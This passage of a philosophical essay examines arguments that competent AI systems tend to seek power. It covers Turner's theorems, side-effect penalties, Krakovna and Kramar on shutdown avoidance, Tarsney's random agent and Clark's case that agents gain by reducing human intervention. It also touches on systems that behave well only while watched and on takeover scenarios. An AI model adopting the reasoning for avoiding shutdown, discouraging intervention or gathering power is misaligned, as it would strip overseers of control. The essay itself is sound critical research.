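A task-bound tendency can still cause trouble. A locksmith told to get a client into his office "whatever it takes" might remove a wall that he wanted left alone. Similarly, an AI system could take far more computing power than its user wanted because the task seemed to call for it. But the locksmith's interest in the wall ends once the client is inside, and she has no reason to stop him from cancelling the job unless she thinks she must finish it even if he changes his mind.

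A defender of premise 5 needs a further premise to get from a task-bound tendency to a persistent one. One candidate is that the system acquires a lasting final goal. A locksmith who wants to be rich, for example, has a reason to think about locks on her day off. Soares needs this premise for his claim about targets, but it brings back the question of which goals the system has and whether gaining power is the best way to achieve them.

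The further premise could also be about habit. After years of practice, a locksmith might fiddle with any lock she sees, even with no plan to go inside. A system with such a habit would gather resources because it had learned to do so in similar situations, whether or not they served a purpose. The habit could do damage, but it would probably be easier to stop, since an agent that doesn't want the resources for anything has no reason to try another way of getting them when someone blocks the first.

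Finally, someone might give the system a task that never ends. If the town council told the locksmith to make sure nobody was ever locked out again, she would have a permanent reason to collect spare keys. Her tendency would still be task-bound, but in practice it would persist. This premise is about what people ask systems to do, while the other two are about how training works. General competence alone doesn't establish any of the three.

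### Watching the locksmith on her day off

The locksmith would open her clients' doors whichever kind of tendency she has, so watching her do so cannot show which it is. Better evidence would be whether she ever sacrifices something on the current job for an advantage that is useful only afterwards. For example, while working for a client who pays by the hour, she might spend ten minutes cutting a copy of his key for herself. The job doesn't require a copy, and the client pays for the time she spends making it.

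The equivalent for an AI system would be a job with a fixed allowance of computing time and a chance to set up an account that it could still use after the job ended. If its tendencies were task-bound, it would ignore the account. If it repeatedly gave up some of its allowance to set up such accounts, across jobs with nothing else in common, it would have a persistent tendency. The researcher should also ask the system to set up an account in a separate trial, because if it can't do so on request, its failure to do so unasked isn't evidence that its tendencies are task-bound.

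The test could distinguish a habit from a lasting goal if it were changed so that the system learns that all such accounts will close when the job ends. If the system was setting them up as a means to a later goal, it should stop, or look for something that will last. If it carries on as before, habit is the better explanation.

Clean trials cannot rule out rare misbehaviour. If a system behaves well in all of 300 independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it misbehaves less than about 1 per cent of the time. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 clean trials. We would hardly call a person "disposed" to burgle if she broke into one of every 10,000 houses she passed, but a system that misbehaved at that rate while doing ten million jobs a day would misbehave a thousand times a day. These limits hold only if the system behaves the same way in trials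 as in ordinary use, which is uncertain because Needham and colleagues have found that models can often tell when they are being tested.

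## How training can turn skills into tendencies to gain power

Training could make an AI system act before it learns what its task is. A locksmith who loads her van before anyone has phoned is in the same position. She doesn't know which tools she will need, so every morning she takes tools for every common kind of lock. Under these conditions, selection for competence might produce a tendency to gain power without giving the system a lasting goal of its own. Training might also reinforce steps that helped with many tasks until they become habits. But it can work against both tendencies, for instance by penalizing the system for the resources it uses.

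### Choosing a route before knowing the task

Suppose a system has to choose between a narrow route, which leads to one outcome, and a wide route, which leads to a choice of three others. In each training episode, the system's task is to reach one of the four outcomes, drawn at random. It receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

If the system knows its task before it chooses, it takes the wide route 75 per cent of the time and always succeeds. If it learns the task only after choosing, the wide route succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the narrow route 25 per cent, so the best policy is always to take the wide route.

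The increase from 75 to 100 per cent reflects a change in the reason for the choice. The informed system takes the wide route when its task requires it, while the uninformed system takes it in every episode, including the quarter in which it turns out to need the narrow one. The uninformed system therefore has a real tendency to take the wide route, not just the ability to do so. This tendency requires no final goal, because all the reward comes from tasks that somebody else sets. It resembles Gallow's bias towards later choices, except that it comes from the timing of the tasks rather than from random desires.

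The tendency depends on the wide route carrying only a small penalty. If the penalty is c, the wide route is worth 0.75 − c to the uninformed system, compared with 0.25 for the narrow route, so the system switches to the narrow route when c exceeds 0.5. An informed system will accept any penalty up to 1 when its task requires the wide route. At a penalty of 0.7, it still takes the wide route 75 per cent of the time, while the uninformed system never does. A moderate penalty can therefore stop a system from gathering options as a precaution while leaving it willing to take the wide route when its task requires it.

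The tasks may also not be equally common, and a route with many outcomes is valuable only if the tasks require those outcomes often enough. If a fraction p of the tasks require the outcome on the narrow route, the uninformed system should take the wide route only when its penalty c is below 1 − 2p. When p is 0.4, the system should take the narrow route if c is above 0.2. When p is above 0.5, it should take the narrow route even if c is zero.

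If every training episode begins with a complete request and ends with the answer, the system never has to act before it has the whole task. But people often reveal parts of a task late. Someone who asks for a report may then ask for slides based on it, and fixing one bug in a program can expose another. A system that does such work has a reason to keep its notes, its file access and some of its budget until the job is over.

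Training on jobs whose details arrive late supports only a tendency to gain power within each job. For the tendency to continue between jobs, the results of one job would have to affect the next, and training would have to credit the system's earlier actions with the later rewards.

### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure power in much the same way as the example does. They treat it as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and define the power of being in state s as

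POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps from now counts γ^k times as much as one now. V*_R(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could get from s if its reward function were R. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E averages over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

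Suppose each route ends at a junction, from which the agent can go to any outcome on that route and stay there. Averaged over the four tasks, the wide junction has a power of 0.75 and the narrow one 0.25, whatever γ is. These are also the success rates of a system that learns its task only when it reaches the junction. Training therefore rewards power in this sense when the system learns its task that late.

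The figures depend on the goals assumed. If every outcome instead gets an independent random score between 0 and 1, the best of the three outcomes through the wide junction averages 3/4 and the single outcome on the narrow route averages 1/2, so the wide junction's advantage falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Turner and colleagues point out that if only the shutdown state earns any reward, even shutdown has the most power possible.

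They also show that seeking power isn't always the best way to achieve one's goals. In their example, one move leads to a junction with three final destinations, and another leads to a junction that reaches two of them more directly. With random scores, the first junction has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But for an agent that cares a great deal about the future, the first junction is the better choice with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour unless the agent wants the extra destination. If the agent learned the scores only on arrival, the first junction would be better whenever the delay mattered little. Telling an agent its goal in advance can therefore make it usually choose the move that gives it less power.

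The formula assumes the agent will make the best possible use of its position. As Turner and colleagues note, there is a policy on which you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore also define power relative to the policies an agent actually knows. Suppose a system has only enough skill to reach one of the three outcomes on the wide route. It succeeds 25 per cent of the time on either route, so it has no reason to prefer the wide one. If it learns to reach all three, the wide route becomes three times as good as the narrow one. In this case, general skills do contribute to a tendency to gain power, because the extra options would be useless without them.

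### Training agents to keep their options open

Some researchers have deliberately rewarded agents for having options. One common measure is "empowerment", the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state it ends up in. According to *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an agent that maximises empowerment will move towards states from which it can reach the largest number of others within its planning horizon. In a fully predictable world, empowerment is the logarithm of that number. The wide junction, with three outcomes, would score about 1.6 bits, and the narrow one would score zero.

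Empowerment doesn't depend on which outcomes anyone wants. If nine tasks in ten required the narrow route, the wide junction would still have more empowerment, though it would have less power as Turner and colleagues define it. They also object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon and can be the same for two positions even when one clearly offers more control.

Even an agent that maximises empowerment need not try to control more of its environment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the empowerment reward is high when the agent could reach varied states and its actions have predictable results. Such an agent might stay in a fairly small area where it can switch between many states.

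*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) finds that language-model agents with more empowerment do much better at text games and at tasks that involve websites or software tools. We would expect this if skill gives an agent more control over its surroundings. The finding doesn't show that the agents seek more control than their tasks require, because an agent that knows which buttons to press will have more influence over a website whether or not it seeks that influence.

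Rewards for future tasks are closer to the example of the two routes. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to stop agents from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase that is in the way. The agent gets an extra reward for still being able to carry out some unknown later task, which would start wherever the current one left off. If it breaks the vase, it can't put flowers in it later. This worked in small simulated worlds, where an agent without the extra reward broke the vase in every episode and an agent with the exact version of it never did.

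But the same reward made the agent interfere with other people. One of the simulated worlds is a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. The agent's task has nothing to do with the dish. Without the extra reward, the agent went straight to its goal, but with it, the agent took a longer path in every episode so that it could move the dish off the belt. The reward encouraged this because no future task can involve the sushi once somebody has eaten it.

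Krakovna and colleagues calculate the strength of this incentive in a world with two states. An agent that does nothing moves from the first state to the second and can never return, while one that prevents the move can still reach both. The extra reward favours interfering unless tasks in the second state are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks in the first. When γ is 0.99, they would have to be at least 100 times as likely.

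Ordinary training would give a system an incentive to keep its options open, even without a specific reward for doing so, if each task began where the last one ended and the system received credit for later successes. If other people used the same environment, the system would also have a reason to keep resources from them in case it needed those resources later. This is much more worrying than simply collecting supplies, although withholding a single item is still far from taking control of the whole environment.

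### What Turner's theorem proves

Turner and colleagues' main results concern agents that know their reward function and follow the best policy for it, so they do not depend on tasks arriving late. One theorem extends the comparison between entering a room and shutting down to any two separate regions, provided the agent has no other way into either. If the first region contains a copy of all the options in the second, reshuffling the rewards favours the first at least as often as the second. To prove this, they take any rewards that favour the second region and swap them with the rewards in its copy. The first region is then better, so every reshuffling that favours the second has a partner that favours the first.

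A related theorem covers agents that maximise only their long-run average reward. It compares the states where such an agent could end up and ignores what happens on the way. If the agent could settle in any of several states other than shutdown, most reshufflings of the rewards will favour one of those over shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while one who escapes can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping, including many that are unrelated to the game's usual score.

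Other results make "most" more precise. In one small environment, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share of reshufflings that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three quarters. It also suggests that only one reward function in a million might favour letting Pac-Man die immediately. But the theorems give no result when neither region contains a copy of the other. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that this kind of problem is general, because in many situations no suitable notion of power will rank an agent's options, and convergence then doesn't predict what the agent will do.

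Thorstad raises three objections to using Turner's theorems as evidence of danger, two of which, about Dreamland and reshuffled values, came up earlier. The third is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe requires that agents pursue enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad thinks that avoiding shutdown mostly matters later in that argument, to explain why people could not switch off a system that was already trying to disempower them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad adds that an agent might want to be well placed to achieve its goals because it wants to benefit humanity or save the whales.

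This objection is just as strong if we replace random rewards with a system's actual training tasks. The uninformed system takes the wide route because this lets it do more of what people ask. We would need to know much more about the tasks to conclude that it would take anything from those people. The sushi agent gives a reason to worry, but only about environments it shares with others and keeps using.

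The Dreamland objection, by contrast, mostly does not apply to the late-task argument. Suppose the narrow route also leads to 100 harmless dream states. If only one of the 104 states has a reward, the narrow route is now better in 101 of the possible reshufflings and the wide route in only three. But if no task ever requires a dream state, the narrow route still succeeds 25 per cent of the time and the wide route 75 per cent. Because the late-task argument is based on the number of tasks rather than states, a defender can agree with Thorstad that an agent would not be fooled by a large number of similar states.

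Thorstad's more general concern, that a threat is not serious if people can easily fix it, still applies, because developers could change which tasks they set or when they reveal them. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) lists "designer neutrality" among its objections. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the system, but we want to know what will happen given the choices those people will probably make. An argument from actual training tasks meets this objection because designers choose those tasks, but its conclusion then applies only to designers who choose in a certain way.

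Thorstad's objection to reshuffled values does not affect the late-task argument when applied to behaviour in training. A single system faces all four tasks, one after another, and needs a policy that does well on average, so we don't have to imagine that it could easily have had other values. The objection does apply to predictions about situations unlike any in training, because what the system does then depends on what it has learned.

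### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to make such a prediction. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, which they treat as a reward function. They also assume that this goal fits the training, meaning that everything the agent did in training was optimal for that goal. Many goals may fit the same training. For example, researchers trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

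Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. During training, the agent never encountered the states it can reach from there, so the training doesn't determine how much it values them. We can therefore swap these states' rewards in any way, and the resulting goal will still fit the training.

Suppose a goal makes shutdown the best option. The agent gets the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those states makes carrying on the better option. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has at least n counterparts that favour carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90 per cent if there are nine such states. If the agent's goal is drawn at random from the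 goals that fit its training, the probability that it will avoid shutdown has the same lower bound.

This improves on drawing goals from every conceivable reward function, since training now rules many of them out. But the agent's goal is still drawn at random from those that remain, which Krakovna and Kramar list among their simplifying assumptions, so the old objection still applies to this smaller set. An agent that has learned to stop when a user closes a document may not treat an engineer's request to shut down as entirely new. If it carries over what it has learned from similar situations, then the possible reshufflings of its values for new situations are not all equally likely.

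Two other assumptions on their list matter a great deal, that rewards are never negative and that the discount factor γ is high. With γ at 0.99, staying in a state forever is better than shutdown if the state's reward per step is more than a hundredth of the single reward for shutdown. If the agent received a negative reward at every step it kept running, shutting down could easily be the best option.

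The proof also requires that shutdown never came up in training. If developers reward a system for shutting down when they ask, at least some goals that favour avoiding shutdown will no longer fit the training. Krakovna and Kramar's result is therefore best understood as a warning about behaviour that developers did not train, and it gives them a good reason to train systems to shut down when asked.

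### When a useful step becomes a habit

So far the system has done whatever works best on average. But reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when high rewards follow it, rather than calculating the best policy directly. This happens even if the system does not understand why the action helped. The Arbital article *Instrumental convergence*, from an online reference work about AI alignment, describes how this could lead a system to gather resources. Normally, a system would seek computing power only if it understood that it is a program and that it could achieve more with more computing power. But if programmers happened to add computing power and the system did better as a result, training could reinforce whatever behaviour was connected with the addition, and the system would repeat that behaviour without having planned anything.

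Steps that help with many tasks receive the most reinforcement. Suppose a system trains on 100 tasks, and asking for extra computing time at the start raises its chance of success by 20 percentage points on 80 of them. On the other 20, asking wastes time and lowers its chance by 10 points. Asking every time raises its average chance of success by 14 points, so training favours it. Asking only on the 80 tasks where it helps does better, raising the average by 16 points.

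A system that can distinguish these tasks should therefore learn to ask selectively. This counts against the claim that competence produces habits of gathering resources, since a more competent system is better at making the distinction. The habit is likely to survive only where it doesn't lower the score. If asking made no difference on the last 20 tasks, the indiscriminate system and the selective one would both gain 16 points, and training would not favor either.

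Like Bostrom's tax return example, the Arbital article warns against assuming that a system needs a special drive to take a useful step. A good chess program often seems to protect its pawns, but it will sacrifice one whenever doing so improves its chance of checkmate.

The article allows that some kinds of development could produce separate drives, as with human curiosity. Information helps people survive and have children, but they are also curious about things that will never be useful to them. The article suggests that this happened because our ancestors spent a long time learning by reinforcement before they could reason much about consequences. Language models usually learn a great deal about causes and effects from text before they practise tasks for reward, so they may have less need for a drive that substitutes for reasoning. This makes the human example weaker evidence than it looks,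 though reinforcement could still give models such a drive.

Thorstad describes a simpler example from machine learning, in which an agent was trained on a game where it had to open chests with keys. The agent learned to collect keys as well as to open chests, and in an environment with lots of keys, it collected those and ignored the chests. Keys are a resource whose only use is to open something, but the agent had come to treat them as worth having anyway.

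Thorstad doubts that anything similar would happen on a dangerous scale in a much more capable system. He argues that broader training should leave less room for such mistakes, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be silly. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, it replied that hoarding would be counterproductive. The argument about broader training is good, because a few chests without keys, or keys without chests, would have taught the agent the difference between collecting keys and opening chests. GPT-4o's answer is much less convincing, because a model that recognises a bad strategy when somebody describes it may still follow that strategy, just as a person can explain why it is silly to check the front door five times before bed and still do it.

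### Pressures in the other direction

The simplest way to discourage preparation is to keep episodes short. When the discount factor γ is zero, only the next reward counts, and Turner and colleagues point out that the bias towards wider regions then disappears if the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. If γ is higher and the wide route takes d steps longer than the narrow one, an uninformed system should still take the wide route when 0.75 × γ^d is greater than 0.25. It will accept a delay of at most one step when γ is 0.5, ten steps when γ is 0.9, and 109 steps when γ is 0.99.

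Short episodes are the easiest of these pressures to apply but probably the hardest to keep up, because developers want systems that can work for hours or days without help, and the obvious way to train them is on long jobs. More unexpected things can happen during a long job, so the system has more reason to keep resources in reserve until the job ends.

Penalties for using resources can work even when the jobs are long. In the example of the 100 tasks, even a small penalty for each request would favour the system that asks only when asking helps. But a developer can penalise only what the developer measures. A system penalised for using computing time but not storage has a reason to economise only on computing time. If it could borrow another team's computers without that use being counted against it, the penalty would even encourage it to do so.

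Developers can also reward systems for stopping, and small details of the scoring matter a lot. Suppose people interrupt a tenth of all episodes. If a completed job scores 1 and an interrupted one scores 0, a system that lets people interrupt it averages 0.9, while one that always finds a way to carry on averages 1. The developer has trained the system to resist interruptions, probably without meaning to. If stopping when told also scores 1 and carrying on regardless scores 0, the system that stops averages 1 and the one that carries on averages 0.9. But a system that secretly blocks the instruction before it arrives still averages 1, so the developer has to look for that and penalise it too.

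Rewarding a system for stopping when asked doesn't prevent it from gathering options beforehand. A locksmith who goes home promptly when a client cancels may still have filled her van with tools that morning. To discourage this, developers would have to train systems to respect limits on what they take or change.

Krakovna and colleagues found such a limit for the sushi agent. They gave it credit for being able to do a future task only if the task would also have been possible had the agent done nothing. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so saving it earned the agent no credit. The exact version of this method stopped the interference completely and still protected the vase. They also proved that it never gives the agent a reason to interfere in a predictable world. A neural-network version, which would be easier to use in larger worlds, reduced interference from 0.64 times per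 episode to 0.05.

"Doing nothing" is hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the developer compares each step with doing nothing from the previous step onwards, the agent has no reason to go back and close the door, because once the door is open, the vase breaks by default. The agent does have a reason to close it if the developer compares its position with what would have happened if it had done nothing since the beginning. In an office full of people who respond to what the system does, it would be much harder to say what would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to future work.

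The Arbital article agrees that an agent might take only the minimum it needs if it had a penalty for side effects and goals achievable with limited effort, space and time. But it treats such agents as a special case that must be deliberately engineered, and it expects failed attempts to produce agents that gather resources by default. The article bases this default on what most possible goals would lead an agent to do, so the claim has the same weaknesses as the goal-based thesis. If training tasks are short and extra resources take a lot of effort to get, leaving out a penalty for side effects would not by itself make a system seek more resources than it needs.

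A more serious worry is that a system might respect limits only while somebody is checking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with misaligned goals of broad scope would behave as people want while it expected them to penalise anything else. This behaviour would earn high rewards in training, which would reinforce the misaligned goals behind it. After training, the system would seek power more directly.

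This explains how such goals could survive training, but not where they would come from. A system that accepts the limits earns the same rewards, so training would reinforce its goals just as much. Pretending is also harder, because the system has to work out when people would notice a violation, and a single misjudgement could reduce its reward. This should count against pretending in less capable systems, but it will matter less as systems get better at predicting what their supervisors can see.

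## How much power a competent system would seek, and over whom

Even if training does give competent AI systems a tendency to gain some power, whether they would be dangerous depends on how much power they would try to gain and whether people would lose any as a result. Some ways of gaining power harm nobody. For example, a locksmith who loads her van every morning can do more than one who doesn't, and the rest of the town is no worse off.

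### What the task needs, and what would help

In his reply to tailcalled, Erik Jenner agreed that an AI system needs some power to do anything impressive. Building nanotechnology, for example, would take many experiments and simulations, and therefore equipment and computing power. But he expected that an optimisation process might by default find a plan that went much further, such as turning the whole Earth into computers or killing everyone so that nobody could interfere. Such a plan would be more likely to succeed, because people might well interfere otherwise. Jenner argued that people don't need this extra probability of success, and that they want the system to let them switch it off if they try.

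Suppose each server that a system rents halves its chance of failing at a task. With one server it succeeds half the time, and with seven it succeeds 99.2 per cent of the time, which would satisfy most users. A system that cares only about the probability of success still has a reason to rent an eighth server, and then a ninth. But even a small cost per server would eventually stop it. If each server costs 1 per cent of what success is worth, the sixth is worth renting because it adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of success, but the seventh is not worth renting because it adds only 0.8.

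Training for success also encourages each extra server less than the last. The twentieth would turn about one failure per million attempts into a success, a difference so small that it would hardly affect training. Jenner's extreme plans are therefore more likely to come from a system that works out which plan is most likely to succeed than from one that repeats what training rewarded.

tailcalled made two points in reply. The first was that people should work out which kinds of power-seeking they want to limit, instead of trying to limit it in general. The second was that a system could accept correction without limiting its power much. It could gather a lot of resources and build powerful infrastructure, but choose not to use them against the people who correct it. Armies are a familiar example, since many could overthrow their governments and never try.

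tailcalled is right that having power and using it against people are different. But the safety of such a system would depend entirely on its continuing to hold back, whereas a system with seven servers could do only limited damage even if it stopped holding back. Jenner wanted to pursue both approaches because nobody yet knows how hard either is.

### Power that nobody loses

A system can gain power, in the sense of being able to achieve a wider range of goals, without gaining power over others, which is the ability to determine what they can do, against their will if necessary. If it learns Portuguese, it can do thousands of new jobs without reducing what anyone else can do. But if it takes the last free server in the office, somebody else has to wait.

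The amount of power a system gains can also vary separately from whom it gains power over. A probe that mined an uninhabited asteroid might gain enormous power without gaining any over a person. A system that changed the password to one engineer's account would gain very little power, all of it over her.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested something else, the others would agree. Each friend has absolute power over the toppings without having taken power from the others. Tarsney thinks this changes when agents want different things and will not defer to one another. One friend can then be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power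 would also have to disempower others.

### Robbing a bank

Gallow separated the claim that certain means would be useful to many agents from the claim that many agents would pursue them. Thorstad adds a third claim, "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some of these means to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the case for catastrophe requires this claim, which is much stronger than the other two.

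Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people try to get some money, far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to gain control over all of humanity. He thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find world domination unappealing.

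One might reply to Thorstad that an AI system could lack the values that restrain him. He answers that a small flaw in its values would not remove that restraint. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that is no reason to expect it to take over the world. Before it did that, it would have to give far too little weight to people's loss of control, or care so much about something else that getting enough of it would outweigh that loss.

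Whether a system's other goals could outweigh its aversion to disempowering humanity depends on whether there is a limit to how much it can value them in total. Suppose a system counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000,000 and each paperclip as a gain of 1. It would take over if that let it make two million paperclips, but not if paperclips could never be worth more than 1,000 to it in total, however many it could make.

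The competence-based thesis comes closer to Thorstad's third claim because it starts from what training rewards, which can give a reason to expect certain behaviour, and because it implies that a capable system would be more likely to succeed if it tried to take control. But it offers less support for expecting a system to seek as much power as control over humanity. No ordinary training task requires that much, so training on these tasks rewards a system only for gaining far less. A more competent system may also need fewer resources for the same job. Developers will probably give better systems bigger jobs, but then the amount of power sought grows with the size of the jobs.

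The goal-based thesis leads to a more alarming conclusion. Bostrom's superintelligence without rivals keeps gathering resources as long as they are even slightly useful, which would come close to Thorstad's third claim. But this depends on which goals it has. Defenders of the competence-based thesis therefore have better support for a less alarming conclusion. To reach the alarming one, they would have to add that training produces lasting goals with a very high limit or no limit, and too little concern for people to outweigh those goals.

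### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney, responding partly to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, tries to preserve what is true in the goal-based thesis. He models a situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. An agent's strategy determines the probability of each outcome, and Tarsney calls each resulting set of probabilities a "lottery". Roughly, an agent has more power in one position than in another if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

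Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its utilities come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. First, swapping the utilities of different outcomes never changes how likely an assignment of utilities is. Second, the distribution does not rule out any assignment. Third, the agent is practically certain to prefer some outcomes to others. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not assume that the utilities are independent, which is the assumption Gallow's readers found most unrealistic.

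A kind of power is a convergent goal if it predicts which of two positions a random agent will choose, whichever permitted distribution the agent's utilities come from. Convergence is *weak* if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power as the one with less, *strict* if it is more likely to, and *absolute* if it does so with probability 1.

Suppose one position lets an agent choose between outcomes A and B, while another lets it choose between A, B and C. Suppose also that the agent is never indifferent between outcomes, and that each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. With probability 1/3 its favourite is C, and it chooses the second position. Otherwise the two positions are equally good and it picks one at random, so overall it chooses the second with probability 2/3. Tarsney proves that convergence is strict whenever one position offers all the lotteries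 of the other and some more.

Absolute convergence requires a position that is better whatever the agent wants. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 50 per cent chance, which leaves 25 per cent for each of the other two. With more money, it could raise the chance of its chosen outcome to 60 per cent, leaving 20 per cent for each of the others. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will take the money if it is free.

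Tarsney points out that such an agent will also take some risk to get the money, but how much depends on what it wants. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0 and 0 would accept up to a one-in-six chance of ending up with a worthless outcome instead, while one that values them at 1, 0.9 and 0 would accept only about a 7 per cent chance. So agents can agree about which position gives them more power and still disagree about how much that position is worth.

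Most real choices are harder to compare, because they open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney compares some of them by relabelling outcomes. Being able to choose between A, B and C then counts as more power than being able to choose between D and E, and a randomly chosen agent is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. But he proves that no ranking of this kind can cover every pair of positions.

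His proof compares two positions, which we can illustrate with ten outcomes. In the first, the agent can eliminate one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a 25 per cent chance and the others about 8 per cent each. An agent that is "easy to please" might value nine outcomes at 1 and the last at 0. It gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position, by eliminating the bad outcome, and 0.92 in the second. An agent that is "hard to please" might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 0.11 in the first position and 0.25 in the second.

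Which of the two positions a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on whether most agents are easy or hard to please. Tarsney's three conditions don't settle this, and he concludes that we would need to know more about how the agents got their goals.

Training tasks might indicate how much power a competent system would seek. A system that solves maths problems earns a reward for one answer out of a huge number, while one that runs a warehouse might earn a reward every day without an accident. If each came to value what training rewarded, few outcomes would satisfy the first system and many would satisfy the second. But the competence-based thesis has not yet justified this step from rewards to values.

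### Close to absolute power

This problem of comparison disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position could be better for an agent that cares only about outcomes. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in what an agent can bring about make only small differences to its expected utility. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts much more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power than about agents in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking power often means giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life.

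Even an agent with a good chance of taking over might not try. Suppose success would give it its best outcome, worth 1, and failure its worst, worth 0. It should try only if its chance of success is greater than the utility it expects without trying. An agent that expects 0.95 without trying needs a chance above 95 per cent, while one that expects 0.1 needs a chance above 10 per cent. A system that gets most of what it values by doing its job therefore has little reason to risk trying to take over.

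Tarsney also considers agents that care about their own actions as well as the outcomes. If an agent may have a strong aversion to seeking power, no amount of power is certain to attract it. But if we know nothing about its preferences, he says, we have no reason to think an aversion more likely than an attraction. Developers of real systems do know something, since they can train a system to avoid seeking power, though they may not fully succeed. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, though he does not claim that the goals of real systems will be anything like random.

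When an agent has little power, we can ask how much it has separately from whom it has power over. Near absolute power, we can't separate the two questions. Unless everyone else defers to it, an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the ones others are trying to prevent, and so has power over them.

### The people who can intervene

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues for an incentive that does not depend on any distribution over goals. The people in charge of an AI system can change its goal or switch it off. If v is the probability that they will intervene and L is the expected loss to the goal if they do, the system can expect to achieve

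X* − vL,

where X* is what it would achieve if nobody intervened. Suppose a system wants to build 100 machines, and there is a 10 per cent chance of an intervention that would cost it 50 of them. It can expect to build 95. If it reduced that chance to 4 per cent, it could expect to build 98. Since the same calculation works for many other goals, Clark concludes that all agents of a certain kind would do better if people were less likely to intervene.

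The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on what kind of agent Clark has in mind. The paper went through 45 rounds of criticism by language models, but Clark does not claim it was peer reviewed, so its premises need particular care.

One premise is that the agent can achieve its goal only if it keeps running, with the same goal, for some time. Clark says that, because of this premise, Gallow's doubts about random desires do not affect the argument. But the premise excludes desires that don't require the agent's survival, and we still need a reason to think training produces agents like Omohundro's chess robot. A system that wants nothing once its job is over would have an incentive to keep running only until then.

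Clark also assumes that the agent can compare any two options and always maximises expected achievement. Clark accepts that the argument does not cover AI systems designed to have no preference between shorter and longer periods of operation, which is one proposal for making AI systems safe.

The argument depends most on the premise that the agent's goal is "settled", meaning that the agent does not think people might know better what its goal should be or might catch its mistakes. Suppose instead that the 10 per cent chance of intervention consists of a 6 per cent chance of a needless interruption that loses 50 machines and a 4 per cent chance that people catch a mistake that would have lost 100. On average, the needless interruptions would lose three machines and the corrections would save four, so the system would have a reason to *want* people to be able to intervene.

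Competence could make a system either more or less open to correction. A system with an accurate model of itself should value people who catch its mistakes. But a more competent system makes fewer mistakes, so it has less to gain from correction, as Clark points out. The most worrying case is a system that makes plenty of mistakes without realising it. The overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found in language models suggests this is a realistic possibility.

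Clark admits that the conclusion is nearly true by definition once the premises are granted, and that it establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size. If a system behaves so well that people have only a 0.1 per cent chance of intervening, it expects to lose just a twentieth of a machine. Almost any scheme to influence them would use more resources than that. Clark also notes that hardware failures and rival agents threaten a system's goal in the same way, so people need not be the largest threat.

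Clark tested whether AI models could work out the incentive themselves by giving eight of them the premises in neutral language. In 60 of the 79 answers, the model clearly stated that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. Models can evidently follow the argument, but Clark accepts that this is no evidence about the goals of any system in use.

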